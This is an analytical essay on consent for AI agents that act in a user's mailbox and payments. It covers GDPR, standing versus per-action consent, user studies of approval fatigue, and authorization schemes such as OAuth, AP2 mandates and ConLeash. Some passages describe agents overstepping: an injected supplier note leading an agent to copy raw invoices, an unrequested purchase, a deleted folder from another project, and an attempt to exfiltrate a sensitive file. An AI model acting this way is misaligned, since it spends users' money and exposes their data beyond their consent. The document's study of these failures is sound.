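When Mara tells her agent to book a trip and connects her mailbox, she often isn't giving consent in the GDPR's sense. Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data. Another is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps at their request before entering into one. The EDPB interprets "necessary" strictly, but it accepts that a shop needs an address to deliver goods and card details to take payment. It adds that consent is "not the appropriate lawful basis" where a contract actually requires the data.

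If Mara has a contract with the company, her agent arguably has to find the conference invitation in her mail to provide the service she is paying for. The company could then rely on the contract, rather than her consent, as its legal basis for that search under GDPR. The agent might still ask for her approval, and her answer would still affect whether it wrongs her by reading her mail.

This makes only a limited difference, because purpose limitation applies on every legal basis, and *Digi* itself was about contracts. The legal basis does affect how a company can justify a new use. A company that relied on the contract can try the compatibility test, while one that relied on consent should, on the EDPB's view, normally ask again. For health data, a contract is generally not enough, and companies often need explicit consent, such as a written statement. A company that relies only on its contract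 may therefore have a problem if the search for the invitation also goes through messages from Mara's doctor.

The GDPR may not apply to Mara herself. It exempts people engaged in a "purely personal or household activity", which recital 18 explains as one with no connection to professional or commercial activity. Using an agent to book a family holiday should qualify. A conference trip might well not qualify, in which case Mara or her employer could have duties under the GDPR. A company that processes data for her is not covered by the exemption, because the recital says that the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. If she ran an agent entirely on her own laptop, the software's maker might never handle her data, and it's less clear that anyone would then have duties under the GDPR.

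### Other people in the mailbox

Mara's mailbox also contains information about people who have not consented. Under the GDPR, a person consents to the processing of data about themselves, so Mara cannot consent for the organizer who invited her or a friend who wrote to her about his divorce. The company needs another legal basis for using their data.

The most likely basis is legitimate interests, which a company may rely on unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override them. Much then depends on what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who emails Mara a conference program can expect her to search for it later, perhaps with software, but would probably be surprised that a company keeps notes about the sender for use in her future tasks. If a colleague mentions her own surgery, that is health data, and the company may need the colleague's explicit consent, which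 Mara cannot give for her.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addresses this problem in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents. Organizations must be open about how they use personal information even if they have no direct relationship with the people concerned. Otherwise they risk what the ICO calls "invisible processing", in which people cannot exercise their rights because they don't know that anyone is using their data. Writing to everyone who has ever sent Mara a message would be impractical. The GDPR exempts organizations from giving notice when it would take disproportionate effort, and a company would probably try to rely on that exemption.

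An agent that deletes what it doesn't need would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the agent often has to read a message to tell whether it's relevant.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data, which determines how much of a mailbox the law protects, and to make it easier to train AI on personal data.

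That second change could matter to Mara, because training a model on her mail is a very different purpose from booking her trip. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that campaign groups were calling the plan a blanket permission for AI training. She also found that the camps in the European Parliament still disagreed widely in early October. The Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text before anything changes. The law firm NautaDutilh notes in *The Digital Omnibus* that the existing rules stay fully in force until then.

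### "Help me with my work"

The most serious objection to tying consent to a purpose is that an assistant has no particular purpose. Mara got her agent to help with her work, not specifically to go to Lisbon. If the company records the purpose as "help me with my work", that rules out almost nothing the agent might do with her mail. If it records "book conference travel", the purpose is clear, but the agent can't help when she asks it to find a contract or move a dentist's appointment.

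The ICO warns that organizations may set overly broad purposes to cover everything an agent could do. It advises them to specify a purpose for each stage of processing and not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. The ICO also expects that agents may use information in ways their developers did not anticipate, and it holds organizations responsible for what their agents do with the data. It does not think the public can be left to manage this alone, since few people have the skills. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, points out that the ICO's report is neither guidance nor a statement of formal regulatory expectations, so companies can't treat it as settled law.

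Some of the people the ICO consulted would rather give agents access to a variety of information from the start, because context helps an agent perform better and personalize its results. For example, an agent that has read two years of Mara's mail would know that she avoids early flights. But almost any extra data might improve an assistant a little, so if usefulness were enough to justify access, purpose limitation would not limit anything.

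A better answer to the objection is that the purpose can come from the task. Under *Digi*, a controller needs a purpose by the time it collects the data, which may be long after Mara signed up. Her request of 2 March is specific enough to supply one. Her later request to find a contract supplies another that is just as clear, so nobody has to write a single purpose in advance that covers both.

This works only if the agent waits to open the mailbox until a task requires it. A company that copies and indexes the whole mailbox on the first day collects everything before there is any task, and "so that the agent can help later" is close to the kind of purpose the EDPB considers too vague. The executive summary of the ICO report makes a similar but more general point that how developers design an agent affects how data protection law applies to it.

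A purpose tied to a task can also be broader than the objection suggests. It can cover every step the task requires, and the compatibility test leaves some room beyond that. In *Digi* the Court described the test as a balance between predictability and some flexibility for the controller. The law can probably accommodate an agent that drafts an expense report Mara forgot to request. EU lawmakers have also accepted that scientists cannot always state their purposes fully in advance, and recital 33 lets people consent to whole areas of research. But that depends on recognized ethical standards for research, and a commercial assistant has no obvious equivalent.

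Tying consent to a purpose limits an agent less when the task never ends. Suppose Mara says, "Tell me every morning which messages are urgent." The purpose is specific, but the agent has to read every message she receives for as long as the instruction stands. The purpose does little to limit what the agent sees, but it still limits what the agent may do with that information. For example, the agent may put a message from her doctor at the top of the list, but it may not use the message to recommend an insurance policy.

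The GDPR's rules on wording mostly concern declarations that a company has written in advance, which a regulator can read and criticize. Mara writes her own purpose, in one sentence, and the company's software interprets it. If the software takes "my trip" to include her hobbies, it has widened the purpose without anyone changing a form. The law's requirement of a specific purpose therefore depends on the agent interpreting her request sensibly, and a company could profit from interpreting it loosely.

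The objection is strongest against agents that look for useful things to do without a request. Such an agent has no specific task that explains why it is reading Mara's mail on a particular day, so a company would have to give a purpose as broad as "help me with my work". The company could instead let her choose a few standing purposes, such as travel and invoices, and have the agent ask before it goes beyond them. Some people the ICO consulted suggested that users could gradually give an agent access to more of their information as it proves that it works correctly.

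## Choosing between standing consent and asking each time

Even if Mara picks a few standing purposes for her agent, such as travel and invoices, someone has to decide which actions within them need a new yes. Products and research prototypes do this in four main ways, and some combine them:

| Arrangement | How it would work for Mara's trip |
| --- | --- |
| Approving every action | The agent asks before each search, booking and message. |
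| Standing rules | Mara says beforehand that the agent may always check her calendar, must ask before spending money and may never delete mail. |
| Review by a model | A second model looks at each action, then lets it through, blocks it or refers it to Mara. |
| Reuse within limits | Mara approves one search for messages about the conference. The agent may run similar searches, but must ask before it looks for anything else. |

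Approving every action is the strictest form of bounded consent, because each approval covers a single step. A rule that always allows something is standing consent.

### The case for a standing yes

People have settled wishes, and repeatedly asking about them can be disrespectful. If Mara has told her agent that she always wants an aisle seat, an agent that checks before every flight treats her answer as if it had expired. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient can leave every treatment decision to her doctor, so Mara can surely leave her choice of seat to software. A product that never let her do so would take away a decision that is hers to make.

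Interruptions take up Mara's attention as well as her time. A question about a calendar search leaves her less attention for the question about a non-refundable fare. Some work also can't wait for her. If the hotel has one room left at 2 a.m., an agent that has to wake her first will probably lose it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes a similar case for Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to, and some companies leave agents running overnight this way. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But the people who turned it on may have been more productive to begin with.

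### The case against it

When Mara gives standing consent, she pictures a few cases, but the rule will cover many others. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) described four situations to 16 people in which clicking "Always Allow" later let an agent do something much more serious. In all four, most participants said they had not expected it, and the median concern rating was the highest on a five-point scale. The high concern is unsurprising because the researchers wrote the situations to show permissions going wrong. The participants' failure to expect the outcomes is more informative, because most of them used AI agents at least once a week.

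Circumstances also change. Mara might take a new job and start getting confidential mail from clients. The agent can change too, since the company that runs it can replace the model or add tools. If she gave it "access to email" in March, when it could only search, it is unclear whether that consent covers sending in June. Miriam Vogel, who heads the AI governance organization EqualAI, argues in *EqualAI CEO* (2026) that an assistant should get only the access a task requires, and that permission to read someone's inbox should not automatically become permission to send mail in their name.

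A mistaken rule also does more damage than a mistaken approval. If Mara wrongly approves one purchase, she loses the price of it, while a wrong rule about purchases keeps costing her money until she notices.

These arguments favor asking each time only if people think about the question before they answer. If Mara clicks "Allow" without reading, she has in effect given standing consent, but she still gets interrupted each time.

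### How biobanks dealt with the same choice

Medical researchers have argued for years about a similar choice. Biobanks store human samples and health data for research, often for decades, so scientists regularly want to use a sample in a study nobody had thought of when the donor gave it.

Under specific consent, a donor agrees to one study with a clear plan. *Sharing and Reuse of Sensitive Data and Samples* says truly informed consent should look like this, but notes that it would rule out reusing the samples. *Dynamic consent: a royal road to research consent?* explains that under broad consent, donors agree to kinds of future research instead of to each use. Critics say this is not informed enough and gives donors too little control. Dynamic consent tries to address that criticism with a digital platform where donors can follow what the biobank is doing, change their preferences and withdraw.

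Broad consent may become inadequate when regulations or donors' views change. Sweden's data protection authority temporarily suspended the biobank LifeGene after it had recruited many donors and collected their broad consent. According to *Dynamic Consent: a potential solution to some of the challenges of modern biomedical research*, the authority thought the consent did not describe the research well enough to satisfy upcoming regulation. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* cites research suggesting that the preferences people state when they first consent do not reliably predict their later opinions.

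*Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* warns that going back to donors each time can cause consent fatigue and lead donors to drop out, and that consent stops being valid once it becomes routine. It also raises the questions of how different a new use must be before the donor has to consent again, and who decides. An agent faces the same questions whenever Mara's task changes slightly.

Asking people which consent model they want is of limited help, because a preference for being asked each time may partly reflect how the question was put. Most respondents to a survey in *Public awareness of and attitudes towards research biobanks in Latvia* preferred narrow consent, with information about each study. But *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* reviews American research in which the number of options offered influenced what participants chose.

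Dynamic consent can also include broad consent. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* raises doubts about the dynamic model but mentions a proposal to let donors choose broad consent on the platform. Mara could likewise give broad consent for calendar searches and narrow consent for payments.

The comparison with biobanks is limited in two ways. Donors who give a biobank broad consent can rely on an ethics committee to review each new study, but no similar body reviews what Mara's agent charges to her card. An agent that asked each time could also interrupt her several times a minute, far more often than a biobank, which might contact a donor several times a year.

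### Consent that sets aside particular norms

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that it is a mistake to demand fully specific consent, because one can always describe an action in more detail. They suggest that the purpose of consent is to waive norms we already have, such as those against cutting people open, taking their property and reading their letters. A person who consents waives some of these norms for certain people and purposes, and the rest stay in force. She needs enough accurate and understandable information to decide whether to waive them, but not a list of everything that will happen.

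On this view, Mara waives the norms against charging her card and reading her mail so that the agent can book her trip. She doesn't have to mention the baggage fee. She also doesn't have to say that the agent may not forward her mail to a stranger, because she hasn't waived the norm against that.

Manson and O'Neill's account allows standing consent. If Mara lets the agent search her mail only when she asks for a trip, it is clear which norm she is waiving and why, but it would not be clear if she told the agent to "do whatever you think would help." How long her consent lasts therefore matters less than whether she can tell what she is giving up.

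The account works best where people broadly agree on the background norms. Surgeons have professional rules and a long history of court cases to fill the gaps in what a patient says. People don't yet have comparable expectations of an agent with access to a mailbox, such as whether it may keep notes on what it reads. Until they do, Mara probably has to spell out more to an agent than to a human assistant.

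### What people do when an agent asks

Developers' own figures show that users nearly always approve an agent's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and by August 2026 the company had reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful user would have approved them too, so these rates don't prove carelessness.

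Anthropic also ran a more direct experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior was being measured. During each session, the vendor replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

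This is good evidence that people stop reading, but the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without supervision. And the commands were plainly dangerous, so the experiment didn't test whether auto mode would detect something harmless that the user had not permitted, such as a museum pass.

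Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on earlier Anthropic research, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people give it more autonomy as they gain experience. They may have learned to trust it or grown tired of clicking, and we can't tell which from usage figures alone.

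Interviews are better for finding out why. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another had three hours to deliver some work and didn't read anything. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approve requests by default. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Three approvals in a row for Mara's museum passes would therefore be evidence of what she means by "book my trip" only if she read the prompts.

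People still pay attention to some requests. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts. Some users probably reject a plan because they want a better one, which has little to do with permission. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a question about the whole job than with one about the next command.

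Prompts also often leave out information a person needs to make the decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Since people write such reports only after something goes wrong, the numbers don't measure how often approval fails.

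Better permission prompts seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name are both fine, so a normal prompt gives no hint of a problem.

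They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20:

| What the prompt showed | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
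| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, including what the user had originally asked for. But each decision then took at least twice as long as with a short description, which is too slow for every calendar search. It makes more sense to ask fewer questions and include more information with each one.

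### When people write their own rules

Standing rules are supposed to reduce the number of prompts while keeping the user in charge. Ting Yan tested this in August 2026 for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 people in the United States who do not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond them: calling the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading bank transactions, and reading private messages.

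In one group, participants decided on every action. In another, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant. In the third, participants first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approving every action | Review by a model | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
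| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excess actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than that of the group with model review, but this gap was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, so a person approved every one that went through. The 53.9% therefore doesn't measure the model's judgment.

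The rules had so little effect because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, participants were asked about 199 of the 245 excess actions in this group, and they approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let through only 15 more, and "never" rules blocked the other 31.

For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". This was understandable, because they could not know in advance that a "never" rule would have stopped two excess actions without blocking any that the tasks required. Elsewhere, "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. The four categories were broad, and more specific rules might have made people more decisive.

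It is less clear why they then approved so much. Part of the explanation could be that people with a "never" rule got no prompts in that category, so the prompts went to more permissive people. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since that figure includes what the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had just set up their own safeguards felt that whatever still reached them was probably fine, but this is a guess, because Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

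Someone who reads "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and clicks "Allow" has consented to it, just as Mara would if she approved the museum pass, so the 133 approvals shouldn't all be counted as failures of consent. The experiment measures how well each arrangement holds an agent to its original task, not whether each approval was valid consent. Some of the approvals do look doubtful. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule meant that participants were asked about a kind of action they had said before the simulation the agent should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have clicked without considering the request.

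The study was also short, taking participants about 11 minutes, and no one's real money or messages were at stake. The three arrangements differed in several ways at once, so Yan can't say whether writing rules caused the weaker blocking. The first recruits were assigned at random, but all later recruits went to the group that wrote its own rules. When Yan analyzed only the first recruits, the gap between that group and the people who approved everything was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 people who wrote their own rules remained in the analysis.

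Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so a company can't show that its permission settings work by citing users' sense of control.

### What the available systems offer

In practice, users often have little choice between constant prompts and no prompts. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, 12 are meant to reduce how much users must specify, and five of those predict the user's rules from context without asking for any. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Most of the proposals therefore depend on the first answer being right and staying right, which critics of standing consent doubt.

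The five commercial agents did better at letting people change their settings, but no better at offering options between standing consent and asking each time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and had no way to approve any in advance. In Codex, users could turn on review by a model, but only for all tools in a session at once. Michael and Roesner tested these products from the outside because the companies do not publish how they work. Their survey shows which designs existed in the first half of 2026, but not how people use them.

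Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in late October it said it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. Many people now get review by a model unless they choose otherwise, and few of them will have decided that they want a model to judge how far their consent reaches.

### Reusing an approval within limits

Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated answers without treating them as final. If Mara keeps approving messages to the same colleague, for example, the agent could propose a rule for that colleague only and ask her to confirm it. Li and colleagues built a prototype called ConLeash that offers limited rules like this from the start. With a normal prompt, the user can allow one email or all future emails. ConLeash also lets the user allow only emails to certain recipients with certain attachments.

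Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with the same 16 people. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they at least sometimes use "Always Allow" just to make prompts stop appearing. Each person completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

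People therefore seem willing to give standing consent when they can limit it. This suggests that Yan's participants may have chosen "ask" because they lacked a rule narrow enough to commit to, rather than because they wanted to decide every case themselves. But the sample was only 16 people, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. The researchers were also testing their own system, and one of them moderated every session by video call. The results cover which options people chose and how they rated them, so they don't show that anyone refused more of the steps that went too far.

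Li and colleagues also compared ConLeash with auto mode on recordings of 50 real work sessions by six software developers. They counted 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had approved. Auto mode stopped six and ConLeash flagged 278. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation. The comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to count these actions. Anthropic has also changed auto mode since. Even so, the result helps explain the high score in Anthropic's experiment. Auto mode looks mainly for dangerous actions, so it can miss safe actions that the user didn't agree to.

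Anthropic acknowledges that when its reviewing model wrongly allows an action, the model has usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it may treat approval of one earlier action as approval of a similar one.

For Mara, a mixture would probably work best. She could set firm rules for the few things she is sure about, such as always allowing calendar searches and never allowing permanent deletion. The agent could then show her the whole plan for Lisbon once, with the flight, the hotel and the €810 total, and carry it out without further questions. It would still ask before buying the museum pass, and the prompt would show her original request next to the price. None of these studies tested that combination, and it works only if the software can tell when an action is not part of the plan.

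## Recording consent so that software can check it

Mara can approve one plan for Lisbon and then leave the agent alone only if software can later tell whether a payment or a search belongs to that plan. The software needs a grant, a stored record that lets it treat an action as already approved. Her sentence of 2 March can't serve as one, because her mail provider and her card issuer never see it. Someone has to turn it into fields that a program can compare with what the agent is about to do. Those fields can capture her €900 limit much more accurately than her purpose.

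### What an OAuth token leaves out

When Mara connects her mailbox, her mail provider shows her a page listing the kinds of access the agent wants, such as "read mail" or "send mail". Each label is an OAuth "scope", which is much cruder than the scope of her consent. If she agrees, the agent receives a token that carries these labels. The agent presents the token with every request, and the mail service checks that it is still valid and that one of its labels covers the request.

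Software can quickly and unambiguously check whether a token permits "send mail", but that permission specifies neither a recipient nor a reason. The same token lets the agent ask a hotel about breakfast and forward a letter from Mara's doctor to a stranger. Yossif (2026), in *Problem Statement*, describes a gap between the moment a person authorizes a task and the later moment when the agent carries out a particular action in her absence. A valid token shows that she authorized the agent at some point, but not that she authorized this action with this amount and this recipient.

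Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. It may hold a token from weeks earlier that still permits checkout, so the retailer sees valid access and ships the shirt. The retailer never receives the instruction not to buy, which stays with the company that runs the agent.

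Services can define narrower scopes, such as the example in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) of a scope that covers only the brightness of one bedroom light. But in a home with hundreds of devices, the owner would have to approve thousands of such scopes. A standard scope also cannot contain a condition, such as a limit of 100 downloads an hour.

OAuth also assumes that people approve access while they remember why they need it. Chen and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday she gets a request for permission to book parks and edit her calendar, with no mention of the picnic. She can grant or deny it, but she can't ask which park the assistant chose or what it costs.

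### Putting amounts and recipients into the request

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, replaces the label with a structured description. For example, an agent can ask for permission to pay $50 to a named recipient, with the type of action, amount, currency and recipient in separate fields. A service can then compare each field with the payment the agent tries to make.

According to Chen and colleagues, this is difficult because the agent has to know these values when it asks. On 2 March Mara's agent didn't know which hotel it would choose or what the room would cost. It could have waited until it found a room and asked about that exact booking, but then she would have been back to approving each step. Chen and colleagues suggest letting the user approve bounds, such as at most $100 for picnic supplies within ten miles, and checking each later request against them.

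Chen and colleagues also distinguish proving what the agent was allowed to do in general from proving that the person agreed to one specific act, such as booking a certain park for $25 on a certain day. A token gives evidence of the general permission, but a dispute over a payment may depend on whether the person agreed to the specific act. Agents that operate a browser make that agreement harder to prove because they can click "Approve" themselves. Chen and colleagues therefore want approval methods that an agent can't fake, such as a fingerprint or a confirmation on the user's phone.

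### The drafts of 2026

Several groups published proposals for better records in 2026 as Internet-Drafts. These are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. They expire after six months unless someone renews them. None of the drafts discussed here is an adopted standard.

In an example from *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), a user tells an agent, "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night." The agent turns this into a rule that a program can evaluate, `amount <= 50`, and sends it to the authorization server, which issues tokens. The server shows the user a sentence about adding "items under $50" to the cart during that day's promotion, which ends at 23:59. When she confirms, the server signs a record of what it displayed, what she clicked and when. The shop checks the rule before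 it accepts an order.

The example shows how easily meaning changes between the user's request and the rule. The agent decided that "cheap" meant $50, though the user at least got to see that. The rule also allows an item costing exactly $50, which is not "under $50", and it limits the whole transaction, while the sentence seems to limit the price of each item. The token's expiry time covers the date, but the rule doesn't distinguish putting something in a cart from paying for it.

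*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, a follow-up draft from July (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), makes such rules the main form of permission and keeps OAuth scopes only as an optional outer boundary. A rule can combine conditions, such as an amount of at most 50 and a time before 6 p.m. The token carries the signed evidence of what the user saw as a separate entry.

The most detailed proposal comes from McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*. Its central record, called a Mission, stands for one approved task and comes about in four steps:

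1. The agent submits a description of the task, with a goal in plain language, the services it needs, any constraints and a mandatory expiry date.
2. The authorization server derives a list of concrete permissions from the description. Each entry names a service and the actions allowed there, and may add limits.
3. The user approves that list, with the goal next to it as context. The server then computes a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered an entry.
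4. Every token for the task carries the fingerprint and some or all of the permissions. Once the Mission expires or someone revokes it, the server issues no more tokens.

A token may grant less than the user approved but never more. A permission counts as narrower only if it concerns the same service or a part of it, includes no new actions, and keeps every limit at the same value or a stricter one. Leaving out a limit counts as widening the permission. If the agent needs more, the user has to approve again.

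Some limits have a fixed meaning so that different companies' software will interpret them the same way. These include a maximum amount for each action and a domain that recipients must belong to, such as an employer's email domain. McGuinness also recommends a separate, narrow Mission for each task rather than one broad Mission that covers everything an agent does.

A Mission can have a purpose field, but only to inform people who review the record. The server must not use it to decide what the agent may do, and McGuinness says that judging whether an action serves the purpose is outside the draft's scope. This restraint seems wise because the agent fills in the field, and could otherwise gain access by naming whatever purpose would be accepted.

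Missions also have a privacy drawback. Each one has a single identifier that appears in all its tokens, so the airline, the hotel and the mail provider could work out that they were serving the same trip. McGuinness accepts this because auditors need to make the same connection.

Nobody has standardized how to turn Mara's sentence into a list of permissions. Two servers may derive different lists from the same Mission, which McGuinness regards as a matter of local policy. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, also leaves this translation outside its specification. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research systems, notes that automatic checks are correct only if the translation preserves the restriction the person intended. Mara should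 therefore see the list of permissions itself, as McGuinness requires, and not just a summary of her goal.

### Payment mandates

Consent records that software can check are most developed for payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Either can be closed, authorizing one finalized transaction, or open, containing only constraints, such as a budget and the cards the agent may use.

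If Mara is present, she sees the final checkout and approves it. If she isn't, she approves open mandates beforehand, and the agent later fills a cart, picks an open mandate that fits, and creates the closed mandates on her behalf. In either case, the shop and the payment companies receive closed mandates. The AP2 specification doesn't cover how the agent picks an open mandate, so if Mara had one for Lisbon and another for office supplies, her agent would decide which one a purchase belonged to.

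According to Eco, a company that has published a guide to the protocol, an open Checkout Mandate can also list allowed merchants and acceptable items. These limits reflect Mara's purpose more closely than a budget does.

AP2 names unclear liability as one reason for a common protocol. Better records help with part of this problem. If Mara has signed a limit of €400 for hotels and the agent pays €490 for a room, the documents show that the payment broke her limit. But suppose she has signed an open mandate with a budget of €900 and no list of merchants, and the agent buys the museum pass. The mandate, the checkout and the receipt all agree. They prove what she approved and what the museum sold, but they don't settle whether Mara, the museum or the company that runs the agent should bear the €60. Her signature may even count against her, since it shows that she accepted a loose limit.

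Fortune makes the related criticism that, in the case of the shirt, the retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider may each hold an accurate record, but nothing in those records connects the charge to the task. The article calls for limits specific to the task, a check before each action and a verifiable link between the companies' records, and it acknowledges that payment systems have begun to put these measures in place. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act of July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, but wouldn't expressly require records that connect the different companies.

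Payment mandates also cover only payments. Yossif points out that they were designed around amounts, payees and payment methods, so they don't carry over to an agent that exports data or sends a message. Consent for an agent to act in Mara's mailbox has to be recorded in another way.

### How ConLeash compares a request with earlier approvals

ConLeash, a prototype by Li and colleagues, offers users limited rules instead of "Always Allow" and works for any tool an agent can call. It sits between the agent and its tools and intercepts each request before the request takes effect.

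First, a language model reduces the request to four parts:

| Part | What it records | Possible values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input scope | Where the data come from | One file, its folder, the whole computer, an internal network, the internet, or the agent's working context |
| Destination | Where the data go | The same list |
| Sensitivity | Whether the data are sensitive | Sensitive or not |
| Effects | What the action does | Read, write, delete, run a program, start a process |

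Ordinary rules then compare these parts with what the user has already approved. The input scopes have an order: a file lies within its folder, and the folder lies within the computer. If a new request is (i, o, s, E) and an earlier approval is (i′, o′, s′, E′), the approval contains the request only if

i ⊑ i′, o ⊑ o′, s ⊆ s′ and E ⊆ E′,

where ⊑ means "is the same as or lies within" and ⊆ means "includes nothing beyond". All four conditions have to hold. Approval to read and write in a folder therefore covers reading one file there, but approval to read doesn't cover deleting.

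ConLeash lets a request run without a prompt if an earlier approval covers it. Otherwise, it asks the user, offering several answers that differ in scope, such as this file, this folder or the whole project, and stores the chosen answer as a new rule. When several rules cover the same request, the most specific ones apply, and if those conflict, ConLeash asks the user.

Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, and these override every approval. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user lets an agent search a folder of sales documents for prices. When the agent later uses the same tool to search the user's home directory, ConLeash prompts the user again because that directory is not inside the approved folder. The agent then compresses a sensitive file from there and tries to email the archive to someone outside the company. The file's sensitivity label carries over to the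 archive, so a rule against sending sensitive files outside the company blocks the email. An ordinary "Always Allow" for the search and email tools would have permitted all of this.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls with 3,538 steps in total. A language model wrote the sequences from the tool descriptions of 13 real services, and the researchers reviewed them. In the results below, "one service" and "several" refer to how many services a sequence used.

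| Type of sequence | Number | Steps decided correctly (one service / several) | Sequences with no mistake (one service / several) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything stays within the approvals | 203 | 100.0% / 97.8% | 100.0% / 85.0% |
| A step goes beyond an approval | 640 | 99.0% / 96.6% | 97.0% / 84.0% |
| A step breaks a prohibition | 141 | 93.6% / 95.4% | 86.4% / 73.9% |
| All | 984 | 98.7% / 95.7% | 96.1% / 82.6% |

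ConLeash flagged all 1,440 steps that went beyond an approval but missed 15 of the 356 that broke a prohibition. Most of its mistakes were unnecessary prompts, which arose when the language model described two similar requests differently. Small error rates add up over a long task, and booking a trip involves several services, so the 82.6% in the last row is closest to Mara's case.

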